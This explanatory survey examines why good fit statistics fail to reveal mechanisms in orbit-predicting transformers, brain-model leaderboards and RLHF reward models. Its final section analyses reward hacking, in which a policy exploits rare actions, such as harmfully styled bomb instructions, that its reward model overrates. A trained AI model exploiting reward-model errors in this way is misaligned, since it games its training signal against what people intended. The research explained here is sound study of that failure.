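In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure on orbits and suspected the bins. The transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers that start out random, so it has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other.

To see how well the network had learned this, Liu and colleagues used a *linear probe*, a linear regression that predicts a known quantity, here the coordinate, from numbers inside a trained network without changing the network. The R-squared was about 0.86. Over bins covering 100 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. They argue that a network can't work out distances, let alone forces, from such a poor map. But the network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must distinguish the bins somehow. They accept that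 it might store positions in a nonlinear form, which a linear probe would miss.

In a simpler problem with one coordinate, they measured how the map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}.$$

With ten times as many bins, the network needs about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and trained transformers on continuous coordinates. At first, small errors accumulated when a model used its own predictions as inputs, and planets crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this. Finally, they varied the *context*, the number of past positions the model receives, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the geometry of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

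| Context | Force, R-squared of probe | Ellipse, R-squared of probe | Error in predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Newton's laws need only two positions because they determine the acceleration at each point. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $M$ the star's mass, then for short steps

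$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \mathbf{a}_t = -GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it toward the star. With 100 positions, a model can instead fit an ellipse to all of them and follow it to the next position.

The model with the longer context predicted better, so someone choosing by fit would have picked the Keplerian model over the more Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to noise. If each recorded position has an independent error, the error in $2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1}$ is $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.2) times as large, whereas fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the noise.

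The fix works only because Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by setting $GM$ to 1 in every system, which makes two positions enough to determine the next. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's and can't be determined from two positions, so a model with such a short context could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

The results also don't show what the original transformer was doing. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), describes it as having learned Kepler's laws, while noting that this leaves out the details of the bins. But Liu and colleagues examined only its map of positions and did not look for ellipses in it, so the Keplerian explanation is plausible but untested for that model.

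### Whether the statistic or the target is at fault

The R-squared of 0.9999 correctly measured how well the transformer predicted the next position, but nobody had measured its fit to the force law, which is a different function. For one planet orbiting one star, Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's law, so exact versions of the Keplerian and Newtonian methods give the same next position every time. The two methods therefore belong to the same Rashomon set, and no statistic computed from those positions, however strict, could distinguish them. Liu likewise writes that "world models are not unique" and gives the analogy of a person who can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations.

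The two functions are related, though. Rearranging the equation above gives

$$\mathbf{a}_t \approx \frac{\mathbf{r}_{t+1} - 2\mathbf{r}_t + \mathbf{r}_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

so in principle one could calculate the acceleration from the predicted positions without any fine-tuning. In practice the bins are too coarse. In one week, the Sun's gravity bends the Earth's path by 0.0145 AU, and each bin is 0.0143 AU wide. Rounding three positions to the nearest bin typically changes the result by about 0.7 of a bin, so even perfect predictions would give the Earth's acceleration with an error of around 70%. Jupiter's path bends 27 times less, and its acceleration would be lost entirely.

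The same problem arose in the ripple example, where a tiny error in the outputs became a large error in the slope. Here the calculation involves second derivatives, which are even more sensitive to such errors. Also, with weekly data in bins this wide, a network can predict better by combining many positions than by working with local forces.

The fit to positions is therefore not evidence about the force, and Vafa and colleagues did not treat it as such. They were testing the hope that a model trained to predict sequences will also learn the laws behind them, so they had to test it on a function it was not trained on.

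### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to test. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged transformer. It used 50 sets of test orbits outside the training range and measured the correlation between predicted and true forces.

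| Method | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on the positions themselves | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance from the star were harder to read from the network's internal values, while the masses were as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues conclude that the transformer had encoded the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it.

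They attribute the damage to the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of 1. That explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star, but not the test on 10,000 systems, where the stars' masses varied and the recovered formulas still made no sense.

Their evidence that the transformer had encoded Newton's law is also limited. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to a squared correlation of 0.83, and the average error in the force was about 25%. When they ran symbolic regression on the probe's outputs, the best formula had the correct $1/r^2$ term but also leftover sine terms. In a simpler candidate, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force wrongly grows with distance.

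Fine-tuning can also make the original model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulations of exploding stars, which the networks predicted poorly. Linear probes for the energy of the gas had a correlation of about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the average error from about 140% to 18%, because the network learned the new task from the fine-tuning labels.

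Neither failure nor success after fine-tuning therefore proves whether the original network had the information. Fine-tuning is still a fair test for people who plan to fine-tune the model themselves. Anyone who used this recipe to make the orbit transformer predict forces would get bad predictions, whatever the original network had encoded.

### What the R-squared of a linear probe shows

Liu et al. and Internò et al. both rely on linear probes, and a probe's R-squared is a global fit statistic. It measures how well the network and the regression together fit the force. A high R-squared shows that the force can be calculated as a weighted sum of the network's internal values, but not that training produced this relationship or that the network uses the force to predict positions.

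In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use untrained networks to demonstrate the first problem. They transformed two known numbers into 256 wave-like signals and fed these to a network with random weights. A linear probe recovered the two numbers with an R-squared near 1 when the network had only about 100 internal units. Almost any smooth function can be written as a weighted sum of enough random functions. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the study by Internò and colleagues, which did not compare its probe with an untrained network.

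The same thing happens in practice. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies linear probes to a network trained to design molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, although only the trained network could design good molecules.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the regression in reverse, predicting the network's internal values from the known quantities. This shows how much of the network's activity those quantities account for. With 1,024 units, the reverse R-squared was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe scored about 1 on all three. A low reverse score doesn't prove that the quantity is missing, since a network could encode it along a curve.

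Liu and colleagues do not report an untrained control for their force probes. They set $GM$ to 1, so the force depends only on the current position, which the network receives as an input. The difference between contexts is some evidence that the probes don't work equally well on every network, since both networks would then have scored 0.999. But a network that receives two positions has far fewer inputs to mix than one that receives 100, so the force might be easier to read from it even before training. Testing both networks untrained would show whether this explains the difference. Liu and colleagues also report the best score from any layer, which makes high scores somewhat more likely.

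An average over all points also does not show where a probe is wrong. The force in these simulations ranges from about 0.08 at the far end of the largest orbits to 100 at the closest approach to the star, with a standard deviation of about 2. An R-squared of 0.999 therefore allows a typical error of about 0.06, which is small close to the star but nearly as large as the weakest forces. At an R-squared of 0.9, the typical error is about 0.65, which is larger than the force at any distance beyond 1.2.

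No probe score can show whether a network uses the force. Vafa and colleagues point out that many different quantities may be readable from the same network. To test this, researchers could change the internal values that encode the force and see whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly, but neither follow-up did so.

Another test could use cases where Kepler's and Newton's methods disagree. When two heavy planets pass close to each other, their paths are no longer ellipses, so a model that only continues ellipses will predict them badly. For this reason, Liu suggests training on more varied problems, including chaotic motion, where the geometric method fails. On such data, an ordinary R-squared for the next position would distinguish the two methods.

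## Identifying a neural circuit whose structure is known

Neuroscientists compare artificial networks with brains using the same kind of regression as a linear probe, except that it predicts the activity of recorded neurons. Many treat the network that best predicts the recordings as the best model of the part of the brain they came from. Nobody knows the brain's true computation, so several teams have tested this reasoning on systems they know completely, including artificial networks and a simulated fish.

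### How neuroscientists score a model of the brain

The best-known ranking of this kind is called Brain-Score. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, describe its procedure for recordings from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects:

1. Show the same 3,200 images to the monkeys and to an artificial network.
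2. Take the activity of one of the network's layers for each image.
3. On nine tenths of the images, fit a linear regression that predicts each site's response from that activity.
4. Predict the responses to the other images and calculate the correlation with the recorded responses at each site.
5. Repeat until every tenth has served as the test set.

If $r_{jk}$ is the correlation at site $j$ in round $k$, the score is

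$$\frac{1}{0.82} \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \text{median}_j\, r_{jk}.$$

The 0.82 is the noise ceiling, here the correlation between two halves of the recorded trials. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.49, so the predictions account for about a quarter of the variance (0.49² = 0.24) in a typical site's responses.

Other researchers use variants of this method. For example, *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) scores every other layer of each network on human brain scans and macaque neurons, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

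### Replacing the brain with a known network

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) scored 15 convolutional networks and transformers on the brain recordings and found that very different designs did almost equally well. In three of the four visual areas, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.016 and 0.023. Either the networks were equally good models of the brain, or the score did not reflect their differences. To find out which, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network and checked whether the matching architecture scored highest.

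Han and colleagues used six candidate networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. CORnet-S is recurrent, so it feeds activity back into earlier steps. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 applies fully connected layers to patches of the image. Each network served as the target in turn. The matching candidate had the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights, except for the Mixer, where the weights were identical. The target's activity had no noise, and they used 3,000 units per layer, whereas experimenters typically record from a few hundred neurons.

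They compared two similarity measures. The first was the correlation from ridge regression. If $X$ holds the candidate's activity and $Y$ the target's, with one row per image, the regression weights are

$$\hat B = \arg\min_B\; \lVert Y - XB \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2,$$

and the score is the median correlation between $X\hat B$ and $Y$ on new images. The second measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), fits no weights:

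$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}.$$

After subtracting each unit's average activity, it measures whether the two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar.

With regression, the right architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but a wrong one did for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When the target was ResNet18, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections. With CKA, the right architecture always scored highest, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high. The difference was clearer when Han and colleagues used all of the target's units. They show the individual scores only in graphs.

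To study what affects the result, they defined an identifiability index:

$$\frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar s_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the wrong architectures. The index was higher for deeper layers. It was also higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for textures and noise, but the texture set had only 135 images and the others at least 3,000, which may explain part of the difference. The average can also hide a strong rival. If the right architecture scores 0.8 and the five wrong ones score 0.85, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the index is a respectable 0.17, although the right architecture came second.

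Neuroscientists often ask about broad design features, such as whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers on three targets, leaving out the exact architecture of each target. The two groups' average scores differed significantly for most target layers, but not for 10 layers with regression and 15 with CKA. Individual scores overlapped for almost every layer, so someone who compared only one network of each type could easily get the wrong answer.

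AlexNet also predicted the brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Two AlexNets with different starting weights learn different functions, so even a model with the right architecture scores well below perfect. Han and colleagues suggest that we may already be close to the limit of what we can learn about architecture from regression scores.

### Later tests with noise and altered weights

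In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) added realistic noise to a similar test. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices from a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. They then had each network in turn generate artificial choices, about as variable as those of real people, and refitted all 20 networks to these choices. The network that had generated the choices predicted them best in fewer than half of the simulations with 100,000 training choices, and in fewer than 80% with 4.2 million.

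Much of the difficulty came from the fitting, which can make different networks' predictions more alike. When Avitan and Golan fitted fewer weights or none, they identified the right network more often, but the networks predicted real human choices less well. They caution that the trade-off may be more or less severe for neural recordings. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compares regression with a relative of CKA on simulated brain scans and other data from a known model, and concludes that neither method is always better.

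Huang and colleagues showed that the score can change even when the architecture and training data stay the same. They took the top-ranked network on the Brain-Score leaderboard and changed its weights in directions that hardly affected its outputs, to make it predict the neurons' responses either better or worse. The score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a wider spread than the 0.074 between the best and worst of seven different architectures. The network's top predicted category stayed the same on at least 94% of images.

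The top-ranked network's range of scores shrank to 0.039 on images and recording sites not used in the steering. But a smaller network's score moved from 0.546 to 0.627 on new images. Members of one Rashomon set can therefore differ in Brain-Score about as much as networks with different architectures. The search deliberately looked for extremes, so ordinary retraining would probably change the score less.

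### An automated search for the equations of a simulated fish

In the studies so far, the candidates were existing networks. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, instead searched for new models of a circuit whose equations they knew. The circuit belongs to a simulated zebrafish larva that turns to follow moving stripes. It has 36 units in three groups. Eight early units receive motion signals from the eyes, 24 late units combine them, and four command units control swimming. The activity of an early unit follows

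$$h_t = (1 - \alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha\,s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the sensory drive and each step is a millisecond. The rate $\alpha$ is 0.01 at rest and 0.002 during a burst of swimming. The late units have no memory, and their activity is a function of the early units' activity at the same moment.

A model received the current activity of all 36 units, along with the sensory drive and swimming state for the next 256 milliseconds, and predicted the activity at every step. Activity runs from 0 to 1, and the score was the mean absolute error. The training and test data came from three patterns of moving stripes, and a fourth was kept for testing under changed conditions.

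A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote programs to make these predictions and revised them, favouring those with low errors. Each search produced up to 500 programs. One search was unconstrained. In the other, the language model also received the circuit's wiring, meaning which units connect to which but not how strongly or with what sign.

To compare each program's structure with the circuit's, Lueckmann and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each unit's activity affects every unit one step later. This gives a 36-by-36 matrix of slopes, which they averaged over 11 states. The connectivity error is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the program's matrix and the circuit's.

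| | Test error | Error on the new pattern | Connectivity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unconstrained program | 0.00005 | 0.13995 | 8.33 |
| Best program with wiring | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |
| Median of top 50, unconstrained | 0.00009 | 0.00833 | 7.58 |
| Median of top 50, with wiring | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.34 |

The best unconstrained program was almost perfect on familiar patterns, but its error was 2,800 times larger on the new one, or 14% of the full range of activity. This was 17 times the median error of the top 50 programs on that pattern. In the unconstrained search, choosing the program with the lowest test error therefore meant choosing one that generalized unusually poorly to the new pattern.

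Lueckmann and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about their view that a low error on new stimuli is strong evidence that a model has learned the right mechanism. Some of the top 50 unconstrained programs had much lower errors on the new pattern than others without having noticeably better wiring. In the middle half of these programs, errors on the new pattern varied almost fourfold, from 0.006 to 0.023, but connectivity errors only ranged from 7.55 to 7.73.

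### Why the data did not reveal the wiring

The best unconstrained program predicted the late units mainly from their own past activity, although in the true circuit they depend on the early units. This is probably because the two groups carry redundant information. In the data, the late units' activity is always an exact function of the early units' activity, and both usually change slowly, so either group's past activity is enough to predict the late units.

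The connectivity test is also strict because it uses states that may never occur in the data, with all 36 units equally active and no sensory drive. A program could have the wrong slopes in those states and still predict well on ordinary inputs. But the best unconstrained program's large error on the new pattern shows that its faults also matter in conditions the fish can encounter.

The second search used the wiring diagram, which already showed that late units do not affect one another. The program still had to find the signs and relative strengths of the connections from early to late units, and those it found closely matched the circuit's.

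Knowing the signs can help too. Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, tried to recover simulated circuits modelled on the retina, with 36 or 96 connections, from their inputs and outputs alone. They scored each learned set of weights $W$ against the true weights $W^*$ with

$$\frac{2\,W \cdot W^*}{\lVert W \rVert^2 + \lVert W^* \rVert^2},$$

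which is 1 for an exact match. With about 500 possible connections, enough data and the correct sign for every connection, the score reached at least 0.9. Without the signs, recovery failed.

For circuits that also have direct connections from input to output, a simple identity shows why signs matter. A ReLU unit with total input $z$ outputs $\max(0, z)$, and

$$\max(0, z) = z + \max(0, -z).$$

One can therefore reverse the sign of everything a unit receives and let the direct connections supply the missing $z$. The original and modified circuits are wired differently but give the same output for every input, so no fit statistic or choice of test inputs can distinguish them, even when the target function has been learned perfectly.

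### A true circuit with a bad score

Lueckmann and colleagues also tested the fish's own equations as a model. With the sensory drive as an input, the error fell to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. When they set only the drive to zero, the same equations did worse than a naive baseline. This baseline repeats each unit's last observed activity, although they call it the mean.

Take an early unit at rest with an activity of 0.5 and a steady drive of 0.5. Its next value is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5, so its activity stays the same and the baseline is exactly right. With the drive set to zero, the equation loses 1% of the activity at each step. After 256 steps it predicts

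$$0.5 \times 0.99^{256} \approx 0.04,$$

and its average error over the whole period is 0.32. The baseline contains nothing about the circuit and still wins.

A missing input limits the score of every model, much as noise does. But the true equations with a drive of zero score below even that limit, because zero is a poor estimate of the drive in a fish watching moving stripes. A model that has learned the drive's usual effect from past data will predict better, although it describes the circuit less accurately. A search based only on past activity would therefore reject the true equations. A poor score alone doesn't show that a model's function is wrong, because the model may lack an input.

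Real recordings always lack some inputs, such as much of what a fish smells, hears and feels. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend using the wiring diagram to identify sensory neurons, then using their recorded activity to predict the activity of neurons downstream. A model can still score poorly when it has the inputs. TiDE, a standard forecasting method, did not improve significantly when it received the sensory drive. It applies the same formula to every unit, even though the drive affects units differently.

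### What leaderboards can still establish

When the inputs are complete, a low score rules out a model. The zebrafish equations then have practically no error, so a model with an error of 0.01 can't be an exact copy of the circuit. The threshold is harder to set for a brain, because a network with the right architecture may also score well below 1. To reject an architecture, researchers need to know roughly what the right one would score under the same conditions, which simulations like those of Han and colleagues can help them estimate.

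Han and colleagues treat ranking models by fit as a first step and checking them against anatomy as the next. If a model requires connections that the brain doesn't have, it is wrong however well it predicts. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) defends predictive scores more strongly. It argues that models built from hand-picked, interpretable features have consistently failed to predict large-scale neural activity, and that a model which reliably predicts a system can also be used to control it. That is a good reason to value prediction, for example in brain-computer interfaces, but controlling a system often means giving it new inputs. The best unconstrained zebrafish program failed on new inputs despite its almost perfect test score.

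Researchers can also make the scores more informative by choosing better stimuli, though the best choice depends on the system. Natural photographs worked better than textures and noise for Han and colleagues, but Bagherian and colleagues needed only about 400 random checkerboards, compared with 630 photographs, to recover one of their retinal circuits.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compares six networks with the same architecture but different training, using stimuli designed to distinguish between them. In the study, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. For random synthetic faces seen from the front, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted these judgments.

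The team then used an optimisation program to generate new pairs. The program treated each network in turn as the true one and looked for faces on which a second copy of that network would predict its answers much better than the closest rival would. On these pairs, two of the six networks did significantly worse than the other four at predicting people's judgments. In simulations where one of the networks supplied the answers, the new pairs also identified that network more often than random pairs did. But the ranking still depended on the type of image, and the network that did best on photorealistic faces was not among the best on synthetic ones.

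Han and colleagues propose stimuli that test a particular structural feature directly. For example, an experimenter could change two distant parts of an image, separately and together, and check whether the effects on a neuron interact. If each unit in a model receives input from only a small patch of the image, no unit can respond to such a combination, so a neuron that does rules out that model.

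## Reward models trained to imitate a known reward

Errors in a learned model can do more harm when developers use it to train another system than when they use it only to make predictions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores each one. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions that earn high rewards. In a computer game the reward can be the score, but nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. Developers therefore often train a *reward model* to score behaviour as people would, then train the policy to score highly on it. This training favours whatever the reward model scores highest, including behaviour it overrates.

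When the policy is a language model, developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to a prompt, and the reward model $\hat r$ learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(\hat r(b) - \hat r(a)\bigr)}.$$

This probability depends only on the differences between rewards. A reward model that adds 5 to every true reward predicts people's choices as well as the true reward does, although its R-squared may be far below zero. RLHF researchers therefore usually report accuracy, which here means the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order.

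Nobody knows the reward function behind real people's choices. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) explains that robotics researchers simulate users so that they have a true reward to compare with. The true reward can be a game's score, a formula or a large existing reward model. Researchers use it in place of people to make comparisons, then train a new reward model on the results. They can then check both the new reward model and the policy it produces against the true reward.

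### Regret and a rare action

*Regret* is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best available one. If $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$, the normalised version is

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J},$$

which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

Suppose a policy has to choose one action. The common actions have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model is exact on all of them. Another action appears once in every 100,000 samples. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 2. This error hardly lowers R-squared, as with the hand-built function that had a rare large error. The true rewards have a variance of about 1/12, so R-squared is about 0.9995.

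An optimiser that considers every action always picks the rare one, because its learned reward of 2 is the highest. The optimiser earns a true reward of 0, and its regret is 1, even though the error affects only one in 100,000 actions in the data.

A reward model with a worse fit can be much safer. If every learned reward is off by exactly 0.05 in one direction or the other, R-squared is only 0.97. But regret, the gap in true reward between the best action and the one with the highest learned reward, is at most 0.1. In a single choice like this, the largest error limits regret far better than the average error does.

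### How low error can guarantee low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call the combination of low error on the data and high regret an *error-regret mismatch*. They measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards, divided by the range of the true reward, and assume that the policy is optimal for the learned reward. They then prove two results that seem to conflict:

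- If the data distribution gives every action in every situation a positive probability, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret.
- For any fixed expected error, there are realistic data distributions that permit high regret.

The results are compatible because how low the error must be depends on the data distribution. In the example, the optimiser picks the rare action only if the reward model misjudges that action and the best one by a total of at least 1. This adds least to the average error when the whole error is on the rare action, where it adds 0.00001. An average error below 0.00001 therefore rules out the mistake. But if the action occurred once in 10 million times, the same mistake would add only 0.0000001, so an average error of 0.00001 would not rule it out. The R-squared needed to rule out the mistake would rise from 0.99988 to 0.9999988.

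In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives the general condition. Regret is below $L$ whenever the expected error $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$\epsilon < \frac{1 - \gamma}{\sqrt 2} \cdot \frac{\text{range}\,J}{\text{range}\,R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L,$$

where $R$ is the true reward, $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before, and $D(s,a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ in the data. No condition of this form can be looser by more than a factor of $\sqrt 2$. The problem is the minimum of $D$. A language model has so many possible answers that the rarest has almost no chance of appearing in the data, so the required error is impossibly small.

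Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give a harmful answer in countless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model can overrate one of these styles with hardly any effect on its average error, because the style is so rare in the data.

If there are enough separate ways to go wrong, a reward model can have a low expected error under any data distribution and still be completely wrong about one of them. Suppose there are 100 bad policies, and no two of them ever take the same action in the same situation. At least one of them accounts for no more than 1% of the data, so a reward model can be completely wrong about that policy's behaviour and still have an expected error of about 1%. Rebalancing the data would only change which policy is least covered.

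These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case and leaves open how many real failures have this cause.

### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers who use RLHF usually subtract a penalty, $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy moves away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this penalty is

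$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\bigl(\hat r(a)/\lambda\bigr).$$

In the example, let the starting policy choose each action as often as it occurs in the data.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | How often the policy picks the rare action | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.001% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.28 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

Training improves the policy despite the error when the penalty is 0.2, but makes it worse when the penalty is 0.1. A safe penalty depends on the size of the error, which developers don't know in practice. If the reward model gave the rare action a reward of 3 instead of 2, the policy with a penalty of 0.2 would pick it 53% of the time and earn 0.38. The action's weight grows exponentially with its learned reward, while its effect on the average error grows only linearly. A rare enough action can therefore outweigh any penalty without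 much effect on the average error.

Fluri and colleagues also prove both kinds of result for training with a penalty. If every action has a positive probability in the data and the starting policy is not already optimal, a low enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the starting policy. This is weaker than guaranteeing regret close to zero. They also show that RLHF with the KL penalty is unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that is unlikely enough under the starting policy.

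### Whether training finds the error

Most real training does not consider every action. *Policy gradient* methods sample outputs from the current policy and make those with above-average rewards more likely, so they can miss a rare output. A *best-of-n* method samples *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With 100 samples, the rare action appears only 0.1% of the time, and the average true reward is 0.99. With 100,000 samples, the rare action appears 63% of the time.

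Policy gradient is slow to raise the probability of a rare action, even when the gradients are exact. Suppose a softmax policy chooses between a good action, whose true and learned rewards are both 1, and a bad action, whose learned reward is 2. Suppose also that each action's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its learned reward and the policy's average. The bad action then reaches a probability of one half after about 7 units of training time if it starts at one in ten, and after about 50,000 units if it starts at one in 100,000.

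Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a general result for simple softmax policies. If the learned and true rewards differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on either one for a given length of time gives nearly the same policy. But the initial probability of those outputs has to shrink exponentially as training gets longer. For an error of 2 on one output in 100,000, the theorem guarantees that the policies stay within 1% of each other for at most 0.7 units of time, during which the policy hardly changes. The result explains why rare errors are often harmless, but it doesn't show that long training is safe.

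Shang and colleagues also show that a reward error can help. In one simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a more likely output had 0.8 and all the others had −1. Training on the true reward moved the policy first to the 0.8 output, where it stalled. When the reward model wrongly gave the 0.8 output −1, the policy went straight to the best one. A reward model with a worse fit can therefore produce a good policy sooner.

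### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the rewards are. Suppose two equally likely answers have true rewards of 0 and 1. A reward model that gives them 0.5 and 0.501 ranks them correctly, but the push toward the better answer is a thousand times weaker than with the true reward. R-squared is only 0.002 here, so it would reveal the fault.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, relate the speed of policy training to *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore make training arbitrarily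 slow, while one that misranks almost every pair of answers can make it fast if it gives one good answer a much higher reward than the rest.

To test this, they used an existing reward model as the truth and trained five others on comparisons it had made. The five differed in how many of their training comparisons were between answers from the starting policy. They also built a perfectly accurate model with low variance by compressing the true rewards into a narrower range without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale.

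| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

They used each reward to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on other answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

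These correlations apparently come from only six reward models, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five trained models in the same order, so those five alone can't show which of the two matters. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and results depends on which reward models one compares.

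In the first couple of passes, some learned rewards worked better than the true reward, whose R-squared is 1 by definition. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and sometimes reversed, so accuracy is still valuable. It matters more for best-of-*n* sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because the method uses only the ranking.

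Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models, the reward model that worked best differed from one language model to another. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but not the largest rise in true reward.

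### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the performance of the policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they trained a policy on the other model and measured how much of the improvement available from the true reward the policy achieved.

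The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.64 for PPO, a common policy gradient method. Accuracy thus accounted for about 57% of the variance with best-of-*n* and 41% with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh, but reward models with similar accuracy did produce policies with quite different regret.

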